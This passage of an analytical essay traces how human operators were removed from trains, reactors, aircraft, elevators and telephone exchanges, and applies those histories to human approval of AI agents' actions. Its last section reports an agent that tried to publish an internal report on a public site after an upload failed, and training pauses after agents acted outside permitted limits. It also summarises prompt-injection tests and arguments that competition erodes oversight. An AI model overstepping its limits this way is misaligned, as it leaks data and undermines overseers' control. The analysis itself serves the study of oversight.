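By then, engineers had changed the circuits and software so that the motors would run only with a live direction command, and the train would brake if its wheels turned without one. Ministry staff attended the tests. The ministry asked six other companies with automated lines to watch trains carefully where they reversed, but didn't make them put drivers back on board. On those companies' trains, the motors would not start if the equivalent cable broke.

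### Three Mile Island and the size of control room crews

Nuclear plants still had control room operators at the time of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so this case is about adding people rather than restoring them. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the plant's second reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the flow, and about half the core melted.

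The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the operators had made it much worse, but traced their mistakes to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and the industry's failure to pass on lessons from a similar incident in 1977. Since the pumps had been responding correctly, one could also have concluded that the reactor needed less human intervention.

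The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to add an engineering adviser to each shift. Under a rule it adopted in 1983, a plant with one operating reactor also needs at least four licensed operators on every shift, at least two of them senior operators. Filling those four posts round the clock takes about 17 people.

Understaffing doesn't explain the accident very well. Two operators, a foreman and a supervisor were on duty when it began, although the supervisor was also responsible for the neighbouring reactor and the foreman was working outside the control room. The new staffing minimum would have added little to that shift. The NRC's other demands, for the adviser and better training, dealt more directly with what had gone wrong.

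The 1983 rule still applies to older plants, but the NRC has accepted much smaller crews for new designs. The rule requires someone at the controls of every fuelled reactor and a senior operator in the control room, so twelve small reactors sharing a control room would need at least 13 licensed people. NuScale Power, an American company that designs small reactors, asked to use fewer. The NRC first accepted six for a twelve-reactor plant. In 2021 it accepted a plan for three, one fewer than the 1983 rule requires for a single reactor, with no separate engineering adviser.

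NuScale argued that its reactors could shut down and cool themselves without an operator or outside power, and it tested crews on a simulator. The same advantage lets a gas plant run with nobody on site. This advantage makes a small crew more reasonable, but the evidence on how crews perform comes from simulations, because nobody has yet run a commercial plant of this design.

In October 2024 the NRC proposed going further in Part 53, a set of rules for new reactors. Applicants could justify their own crew size instead of meeting a fixed minimum. Plants that would stay safe without any action by operators could use people with a less demanding licence. Like flight engineers, operators are most likely to keep their jobs on equipment that already uses them, and regulators reconsider whether they are needed when a manufacturer submits a new design.

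### New software for the 737 MAX, but the same two pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A flight-control program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. This helped airlines avoid expensive retraining, which was a selling point against the Airbus A320neo. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training. It had also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within seconds.

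Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time it was triggered, and push no harder than the pilots could counteract. The FAA also required simulator training, but it did not require a third pilot.

There was some evidence that a third pilot could help. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. Bloomberg reported that an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out how to disable the system, and the flight landed safely. One flight can't show how often a third pilot would help, and correcting the software protected every flight at much lower cost. Regulators had full authority over the crew and two well-publicised disasters to justify using it, but they chose to change the aircraft and the training instead of adding a pilot.

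### One robotaxi company closed while others grew

An accident can also end one company's service without ending the technology. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging and suspended its permits for driverless cars. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide.

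Cruise put human drivers back in some of its cars in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December. The accident ended Cruise's driverless service but barely interrupted the industry, since Waymo kept running and expanded into more cities. The accident's apparent effect therefore depends on whether one counts companies, vehicles or the whole industry.

### Three explanations

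People can return quickly only if the system has a manual mode, but having one doesn't determine how long they stay, so it can't fully explain the different outcomes. A telephone company that has scrapped its switchboards can't put operators back the next morning. Washington and Yokohama both had manual modes, yet people drove the trains for fifteen years in Washington and three months in Yokohama. The 737 MAX pilots could switch off the motor that MCAS used, and the size of their crew didn't change.

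Whether the employer still had trained operators better explains the two rail cases. WMATA was already paying an operator in every cab, so manual driving added little to its wage bill. Rides were rougher and trips slower (the Red Line's end-to-end trip became eight minutes shorter after automatic driving returned), but WMATA could tolerate that. The Yokohama company had to staff trains that normally ran without employees, and could not immediately run a full service. It had a much stronger reason to finish the repairs and remove the staff again. Other differences matter too, since WMATA had a large, ageing network with several safety problems at once, while Yokohama had one short line with one clear fault.

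Regulators' powers matter, but they explain less about who first brings operators back. WMATA switched to manual driving on its own, when federal transit officials said they lacked the authority even to require event recorders on trains. The regulator had more influence over the return to automatic driving, because by 2025 the safety commission could stop WMATA from extending it. After Three Mile Island, the NRC used its power to set minimum crews across the industry, whereas the Texas City explosion led to no federal minimum for refinery control rooms. The FAA had power over the 737 MAX similar to the NRC's over nuclear plants, but left the crew requirement unchanged.

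The cause of the accident also seems to matter, which none of the three explanations covers. In Yokohama and on the 737 MAX, engineers could identify and correct a specific fault, and after that there was little argument for keeping extra people. The Kemeny commission found problems with how people understood and ran the plant, which no single repair could fix. Washington doesn't fit this pattern well, because investigators identified the faulty circuits within about a year, yet manual driving continued for another fourteen years.

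### Why these cases can't give a rate

The four cases in the table and Cruise are far too few to estimate how often such accidents lead to a lasting increase in staff, even if they had been drawn at random. One of the five did, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true share of under 1% to about 70%.

These accidents aren't a random sample either. They are famous, and accidents often become famous because they led to big changes. Many others probably led only to a repair and a memo. But a list of accidents would also leave out any employer that quietly kept an operator after a near-miss.

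A useful dataset would include every serious accident and near-miss on a given kind of system over a fixed period, including those that did not change staffing. For each one, researchers would need the number of people in the post just before it and one, five and ten years later, along with its cause, the cost of bringing people back and any order from a regulator. They would also need staffing figures for similar systems that had no accident, because employers change staffing for other reasons. Rail and aviation regulators already investigate accidents systematically, so the hardest part would be collecting the staffing records.

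## How long removal took and what set its pace

Accidents sometimes brought operators back, but they do little to explain why removal took decades. The table gives the three dates for each case. Removal counts as nearly complete when the number of operators has fallen to about a tenth of its peak. An asterisk marks an estimate.

| Case | First service without the operator | Mass removal began | Near-completion, or latest figure | Removal lag |
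|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators (US) | 1890s | 1950 | About 1988* | About 95 years* |
| Local telephone exchanges (US) | 1892 | 1919 | 1978, last Bell exchange | 86 years |
| Flight engineers on jets | Mid-1960s | Early 1980s* | 2000s* | About 40 years* |
| Metro drivers (world) | 1981 | Not yet | At most 11% of track, end of 2023 | At least 45 years |
| Factories and process plants | Early 1980s, night machining* | Unclear | Refineries still staffed | At least 40 years* |
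| Haul truck drivers (world) | About 2008* | Not yet | 4.2% of trucks, drills and loaders* | At least 18 years |
| Mortgage decisions (US) | 1995 | 1998 | About two-thirds of new loans used the software in 2023 | At least 31 years |
| Customer service, first contact | By 2005, phone menus* | Not yet | 2.8 million US representatives in 2024 | At least 21 years |

The elevator estimate assumes that the number of operators kept falling after 1970 as fast as in the 1960s, when it roughly halved. The telephone lag is measured to the automation of the last Bell exchange, so it is somewhat too long by comparison. The number of telephone operators doesn't give a better date. While machines took over most of the remaining local exchanges between 1950 and 1970, Census Bureau figures show the number of operators rising from about 370,000 to 420,000, because the total includes long-distance and private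 switchboards.

### Choosing the starting date

The elevator lag depends mostly on which machine starts the clock:

| Starting date | What the elevator could do | Lag to 1988* |
|---|---|---|
| 1890s | Answer one call at a time | About 95 years |
| 1925 | Collect several passengers, in light traffic | 63 years |
| 1950 | Run as an automatic group in a busy office | 38 years |

Changing the end point matters much less. If near-completion meant a fifth of the peak instead of a tenth, the date would be about 1979. The 1890s are the right starting point for apartment houses but a misleading one for large offices, because starting there includes some sixty years when office owners had no suitable machine to buy.

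Counting from a later starting date also shortens the other two completed transitions. The telephone transition took 59 years if the count starts with AT&T's first dial exchange in 1919. Flight engineers disappeared about 20 years after manufacturers offered large jets that didn't need them.

### How long new technologies take to arrive

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied similar delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they found that countries adopted these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention.

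Records often begin long after a technology arrived, so researchers inferred the arrival date from the shape of later growth. Use of a new technology typically grows quickly at first and then levels off. If growth is still slowing sharply in one country when it has settled down in another, the first country probably started later. This method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

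In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35. The lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. Their method produced usable dates for only 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. In nearly a third of all combinations, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented.

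*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, an update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies and gives an average adoption time of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years, personal computers 14 and 4G mobile networks 2. The times get shorter partly because the records stop in 2023. 4G began in 2009, so a country that takes thirty years to adopt it can't yet appear in the average. Some fairly recent inventions also spread slowly, including solar power, which took 56 years.

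These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, which is closer to the start of a removal lag than to its end. The United States had driverless elevators and automatic exchanges very early but took most of a century to finish removing their operators. Shorter arrival times therefore don't imply that removal after arrival has also sped up.

### Tractors, horses and wages

Farm tractors are a standard example of a useful machine that spread slowly. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. The inflation-adjusted price of a tractor changed little after 1920, so farmers seemingly had as much reason to buy one in the 1920s as in the 1940s.

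Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so switching saved farmers less when farm wages fell by half in the early 1930s and more when wages doubled in the 1940s. An index of tractor quality also more than doubled between 1920 and 1955.

To test this, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land each year, with nothing such as habit, ignorance or trouble borrowing to slow them down. Given the actual prices and wages, the model predicted the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960 quite closely. With wages held at their 1910 level, its prediction was about 30% too low by the late 1950s, and with tractor quality held at its 1910 level, it was far too low throughout.

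The test is less demanding than it sounds, because some of the model's settings were chosen to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years is a real prediction. A good fit also shows only that financial reasons alone could explain why farmers waited. It doesn't rule out other reasons.

The same argument applies to operators. Suppose wages rise 2% a year while the cost of running without an operator falls 2% a year. An employer whose machine would cost 50% more than the operator should wait about ten years, and one whose machine would cost three times as much should wait about 27. Someone who knew only that the machine existed would mistake these delays for stubbornness. Large telephone exchanges converted before small ones for much the same reason.

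### Electric motors and the factory around them

The economic historian Paul David explained another famous delay, the switch from steam to electric power in factories. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Horsepower figures compiled by Atack and Bateman in *Power in manufacturing* put the share at about 25% in 1909 and nearly 80% by 1929.

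David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow start of factory electrification largely to old factories that were still usable. In these factories, a steam engine drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Many owners added electric motors, each turning one section of shaft for a group of machines, and left the rest of the factory as it was.

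The larger gains came from putting a motor on every machine. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could occupy a lighter, single-storey building, with its machines arranged in the order of the work. One department could stop for changes without halting the others. Devine concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that the extra output from the same equipment and labour mattered more than the energy saved. But few owners would demolish a serviceable factory for these gains, so most of the redesign happened only when companies built new plants in the 1920s.

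The evidence fits this account. During the 1920s the amount of capital needed per unit of output fell in all but two of 17 industry groups, and the fall was correlated with greater electrification. But electricity had also become cheaper, investment was strong, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think the combination of these changes mattered, which is plausible, but it means their comparison can't show how much of the gain came from redesign alone.

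As with the single-storey factory, the employer has to pay for much more than the machine that replaces the operator. AT&T also needed new directories and billing, and a converted metro also needs platform doors.

### Was the machine simply unfinished?

A sceptic could say that most of these delays happened simply because the early machines couldn't do the whole job, and that employers removed operators quickly once the machines could.

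Tractors provide the best evidence that a machine's limits could delay replacement. Early models sat too low to drive through growing corn without crushing it, so a corn farmer couldn't replace all his horses at any price. Gross (2016), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, found that these tractors made up 96% of the leading manufacturers' output from 1917 to 1928. The Farmall, which could work among rows of corn, went on sale in 1925, and competitors copied it.

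Gross then compared Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, tractors spread faster where farmers grew more wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. The result held after adjusting for farm size, local prices and government relief. It also shows a weakness in Manuelli and Seshadri's model, which uses one measure of tractor quality for the whole country, although the same tractor could be excellent in Kansas and nearly useless in Iowa.

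The objection explains most of the delay in removing elevator operators from busy offices before 1950, and perhaps AT&T's delay before 1917. But it doesn't explain why removal took so long afterwards. Firemen stayed on diesel locomotives for decades, and the last Bell exchange converted half a century after the first large cities did.

Whether a machine can do the whole job also depends on how much customers are willing to do themselves. The Richmond Fed recounts that the Bell companies at first rejected automatic switching partly because callers would have to dial. They valued the operators' flexibility and used automatic equipment only as a stopgap in places too small to justify an operator. Bell later adopted automatic switching even though callers still had to dial.

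### Fast at one site, slow across an industry

At individual sites, removal generally came after a long delay but then happened quickly. A telephone cutover took minutes, and the Bagdad copper mine converted all its trucks in about two years.

Removing operators from a whole industry could take decades. The number of elevator operators fell only 18% in the decade after the breakthrough in Dallas, and by the estimate used above, it took about 33 years to fall from 90% of its peak to 10%. Research cited by Manuelli and Seshadri found that most innovations take 15 to 30 years to spread from 10% to 90% of their eventual use, so elevator operators disappeared slightly more slowly than most innovations spread.

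The long life of old equipment can by itself make removal take decades. If elevators last 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, owners replace one in 30 each year. Even if every new elevator is automatic, replacing 90% of the old ones takes 27 years. Owners can convert elevators sooner, as the Empire State Building's owners did, but only if the savings cover the cost of discarding equipment that still works.

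Mortgage lending comes closest to fast removal across an industry. Lenders didn't have to wait for large machines to wear out, and within five years of its release, Fannie Mae's software handled most of the loans the company bought, but underwriters kept the harder cases. Removal hasn't gone far enough in metros, haul trucks and customer service to test the second half of the pattern.

### Which causes the cases can separate

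The next table shows roughly which conditions applied in each case. "Safe to stop" stands in for the cost of a failure.

| Case | Rivals | Long-lived equipment | Closed surroundings | Outside veto | Safe to stop | Users had to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone exchanges | Few | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Flight engineers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
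| Metro drivers | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Usually | Slightly |
| Refinery operators | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Haul truck drivers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mortgage decisions | Yes | No | Not applicable | No | Yes | No |
| Customer service | Yes | No | No | Recently | Yes | Yes |

Six yes-or-no conditions allow 64 combinations, so eight cases are too few to separate the conditions' effects statistically. Comparisons within a single case are more useful because more of the other conditions stay the same.

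The Boeing 737 provides the clearest evidence of how vetoes affected the pace of removal. Arbitrators kept a third pilot at United but not at Aloha. The two airlines flew the same aircraft under the same federal rules, though Aloha had easier flying conditions.

In Paris and at the airlines, new equipment ran without operators while older equipment still had them. The public company that opened a new driverless line in Paris in 1998 didn't finish converting an old one until 2012. Airlines flew new 767s without flight engineers but kept engineers on their 727s. These comparisons can't show whether the delay came from the difficulty of retrofitting old equipment or from the years of use it had left, because conversion is cheapest when equipment is due for replacement anyway.

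Danger and the power to veto the removal of operators usually occur together, because regulators impose crew rules where failures kill people. Refineries are a partial exception, since companies kept console operators without any federal rule on crew size, although BP kept too few at Texas City. Danger can lead companies to keep operators without a legal requirement, but they may not keep enough to do the job safely.

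User acceptance is hard to separate from the quality of the machine. People who distrusted automatic elevators or dislike chatbots may have correctly judged that the machines worked poorly. Lenders met little resistance and had only software to install, so either fact could explain why they automated quickly.

The effect of competition is the hardest to isolate. Building owners had competitors and took less time than AT&T to finish once mass removal began, but they also had no network to keep running. Rio Tinto, which has competitors, removed drivers from long-distance trains before other railways did, but it also controls its whole railway.

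## What the histories imply for AI agents

An AI agent's operator is whoever approves its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally waited for its user to approve each action, such as running a command. Removing the operator means that in normal use nobody is assigned to approve each step, even if someone sets the task and checks the finished work.

### The old conditions, applied to agents

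| Condition | How it applies to AI agents | Likely effect on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery to install | Almost none for office work | Faster |
| Updates | As often as weekly | Mixed |
| Surroundings | Open, since agents read text that strangers wrote | Slower |
| Certification | Rare | Faster |
| Union veto | Weak | Faster |
| Undoing an error | Sometimes easy, sometimes impossible | Depends on the task |

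An employer can start using AI agents without waiting for machinery such as elevators or trains to wear out, but the agents may have to work with old software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Adopting AI tools raised the number of code changes a developer submitted by about 44% in collections of code started since 2022. In older collections the increase was about 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

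Frequent updates let a supplier correct a fault everywhere at once, but they make it hard to build a safety record like that of the two-pilot jets. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of coding agents as they stood on 17 July 2026. When it published the results three weeks later, it warned that OpenAI had since updated its product.

That comparison tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of 720 attacks succeeded against its latest models with automated checks switched on. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of about 0.4% could produce that result, and a busy agent may read thousands of pages. Keeping outside material away from an agent, as a mine keeps strangers out of its truck zone, would make the agent much less useful.

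Companies need few outside certifications before they use an AI agent. American bank regulators have long expected banks to validate their models, but their 2026 guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Medicine is stricter, and Harvard's JOLT Digest describes legal requirements that a person approve high-stakes decisions by diagnostic software.

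Unions have little reason to defend human approval of AI agents' actions, because the people who give it usually keep their jobs when they no longer have to do this chore. Locomotive firemen never volunteered to leave the cab, but Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking before running commands.

Stopping an agent is easy, but undoing what it has already done may not be. Nobody can recall a leaked document, for example, the way a programmer can restore an edited file in seconds. Inside Anthropic, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt.

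### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them happen on different timescales. A model that can assess insurance claims isn't yet a product. An insurer that buys the product has to train its staff, and may have to change its contracts, job descriptions and procedures before it saves any money. A better model does little to speed up these later steps.

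Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that earlier technology has sped up the easy parts of many jobs, so the remaining parts are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints.

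They expect people to remain part of the work. They think that as AI improves, controlling it will make up more and more of people's jobs, as happened to console operators and haul truck controllers. Unreliable agents would be another reason to keep people. Both men helped write a 2026 paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

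AT&T's conversion to dial and the electrification of factories fit this argument well, because both needed far more than a working machine and took decades. But much of that delay came from old equipment that still worked, and companies can adopt agents without waiting for such equipment to wear out.

The way people use software can also change quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI began choosing the model automatically. A supplier can sometimes get people to use a tool they already have by changing a default setting. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that this was starting to happen across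 the industry.

### The case that rivals won't wait

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects competition to gradually remove human oversight of AI. In a hypothetical story in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), people at first check an AI's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, companies drop the checks to save time and money. Companies that refuse to hand over decisions lose business to those that do. Hendrycks compares this to natural selection because AI systems vary and companies copy the successful ones, so the systems that spread may not be the ones people would have chosen.

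*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies with strict human oversight could become uncompetitive. It also describes other pressures to replace people with AI. An employer can copy an AI system but has to train each person. Employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to software. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which leaves fewer who could check the machines.

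This extends the rival-firm argument by also counting the time a machine spends waiting for its operator. Approval becomes a bigger handicap as agents get faster. Suppose an agent finishes a step in ten minutes and then waits two hours for approval. The wait takes up 92% of the total time. If the next model needs only one minute, the wait takes up over 99%, even though the approver is no slower and no more expensive than before.

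The iron ore mines show how quickly a threatened industry can drop a practice it has defended for decades. Mortgage lenders adopted automated underwriting partly because rivals could use it to approve borrowers whom lenders without it had to refuse. Texas City fits Hendrycks's account uncomfortably well, since BP had years of warning that one console operator wasn't enough and saved money until the explosion.

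Airlines compete fiercely, but they have kept two pilots because regulators hold every airline to the same minimum. Lenders compete too, but they still pay underwriters to judge difficult cases.

Neither Hendrycks nor Kulveit and colleagues measure how fast companies are dropping oversight. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like theirs assume uninterrupted technical progress. Kulveit and colleagues might reject the comparison with elevators and trucks. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left other tasks for people to move to, whereas AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work. They mainly fear that humanity will lose influence over the economy, culture and governments, and histories of single occupations cannot test whether that will happen.

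Narayanan and Kapoor, like Hendrycks, predict that a person who has to approve every AI decision will usually become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe system. They disagree with Hendrycks about whether other kinds of control will last. Both sides could be right about the pace of change, because AI agents could take decades to spread through the economy while each company that adopts them stops approving individual steps within months. Elevators and telephone exchanges followed much the same pattern.

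### Who still approves each action

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Code as reposted by The Greek Courier, found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is supervisory control. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, to more than 45 minutes, but the typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds.

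On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automated checks the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans. Software now checks each of an agent's actions, allows safe ones and blocks dangerous ones. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Large organisations could still choose manual approval as their default, and Anthropic gave their administrators more time to review the change. In October Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most of its apps.

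Anthropic justified the change partly by showing how poorly people did the job. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones:

| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89%) |
| Blocked by testers but not by the check | 6 |

Having a person approve every command in addition to the automated check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Bainbridge's warning about monitoring also applies to approving, since testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

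People would probably do better at work than they did in the test, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also sells the product it was defending. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which is evidence that people can pay attention when they are shown a plan instead of a single command. Asking people fewer and more important questions may preserve more real oversight than asking them to approve everything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

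Anthropic has also reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. To "lead" a task means that the AI does most of it from a general request while a person supervises the AI, corrects its course and approves the results. By this definition there is still a human operator, but as Bodkin and colleagues note, that person doesn't have to understand what they approve.

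### When output outgrows review

By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the code changes at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. Over the study, which began in January 2024, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, and the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

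The share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but there were 3.1 times as many changes, so people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many as before. As with the weavers, growing output has so far offset the labour saved on each unit.

The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, so thinner review hadn't caused an obvious drop in quality. This is only mildly reassuring, because He and colleagues could not see outages or code that would be hard to maintain later. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so it probably changed faster than most companies.

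Open-source projects show a similar trend. Bodkin and colleagues examined projects from 224 organisations and found that by June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had on all changes in early 2024. Longer changes may explain part of the fall. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people made changes with AI, project members closed most of them without any explicit review.

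### One reviewer and six agents

Suppose a programmer has six hours a day to review agents' work. Each agent finishes eight changes a day, and a proper review of each change takes 15 minutes. The programmer can review 24 changes a day, enough for three agents.

With six agents, 48 changes arrive each day. In the queueing model used for trucks, a stopped machine adds no more work until someone helps it, but an agent that moves on to its next task keeps producing changes. The backlog therefore grows by 24 changes a day, and the programmer is five days behind after a five-day week.

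The employer could make the agents wait, but then six agents would produce no more than three would. It could also shorten the reviews, or use software to pick out the riskiest changes for review. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a serious fault, and that a review catches 40% of the faults in the changes it covers if it lasts 7.5 minutes, 60% if it lasts 15 minutes and 75% if it lasts 30 minutes. Suppose too that the riskiest quarter of changes contains 80% of the faults, and that the agents quickly fix whatever the reviewer finds.

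| Arrangement | Changes released per day | Faulty changes released per day | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, 15 minutes on every change | 24 | 0.48 | 2% |
| Six agents, 7.5 minutes on every change | 48 | 1.44 | 3% |
| Six agents, 30 minutes on the riskiest quarter | 48 | 0.96 | 2% |
| Six agents, no human review | 48 | 2.40 | 5% |

Selective review doubles output without raising the share of faulty changes if the software ranks the changes accurately by risk. If the quarter rated riskiest contained only 25% of the faults, as a random quarter would on average, about 4% of released changes would be faulty.

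Selective review prevents 1.44 faults a day, so a reviewer who costs $400 a day is worth paying if the average fault costs more than about $280. An employer might therefore drop human review where mistakes are easy to undo and keep it for payments or customer records. The employer has much less reason to keep a reviewer if someone else bears the cost of mistakes.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing after their agents acted outside their permitted limits. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer and restarted its largest planned run at the end of August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

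These pauses interrupted the development of new models but did not restore step-by-step approval for customers. Anthropic made automated checks its default that same summer. An accident in a customer's own business would be a better test of whether companies bring human approvers back.

### Signs of faster or slower removal

In the fastest earlier case, software came to handle most of Fannie Mae's mortgage purchases in about five years. If agents moved at a similar pace, counting from the change of default in August 2026, they would take most of their important actions without human approval by about 2031.

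| Measure | Sign of faster removal | Sign of slower removal |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments | Most run without a person's approval before 2031 | People still approve most of them after 2031 |
| Number of reviewers | Falls while agents' output grows | Holds steady or grows |
| Response to a serious accident | Approval returns for a few months, or not at all | Approval returns and lasts for years |
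| Law | Regulators accept automated checks in place of a person | Every competitor has to keep a person |

Removal could be slower than in mortgage lending and still be much faster than in elevators.

Counting approvals could overstate human oversight, because a company can keep an approver who no longer reads the requests. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules on human oversight require a demonstrated ability to override the system. Companies could test this ability by occasionally planting a dangerous command, as Anthropic did, and recording how often reviewers catch it.

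Bodkin and colleagues propose having independent auditors question developers about work they have approved, without letting them use AI to answer. If a fraction *p* of approved projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90. Auditors could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with a small number of audits, but they could easily miss an isolated one. No AI laboratory has yet tried these audits.
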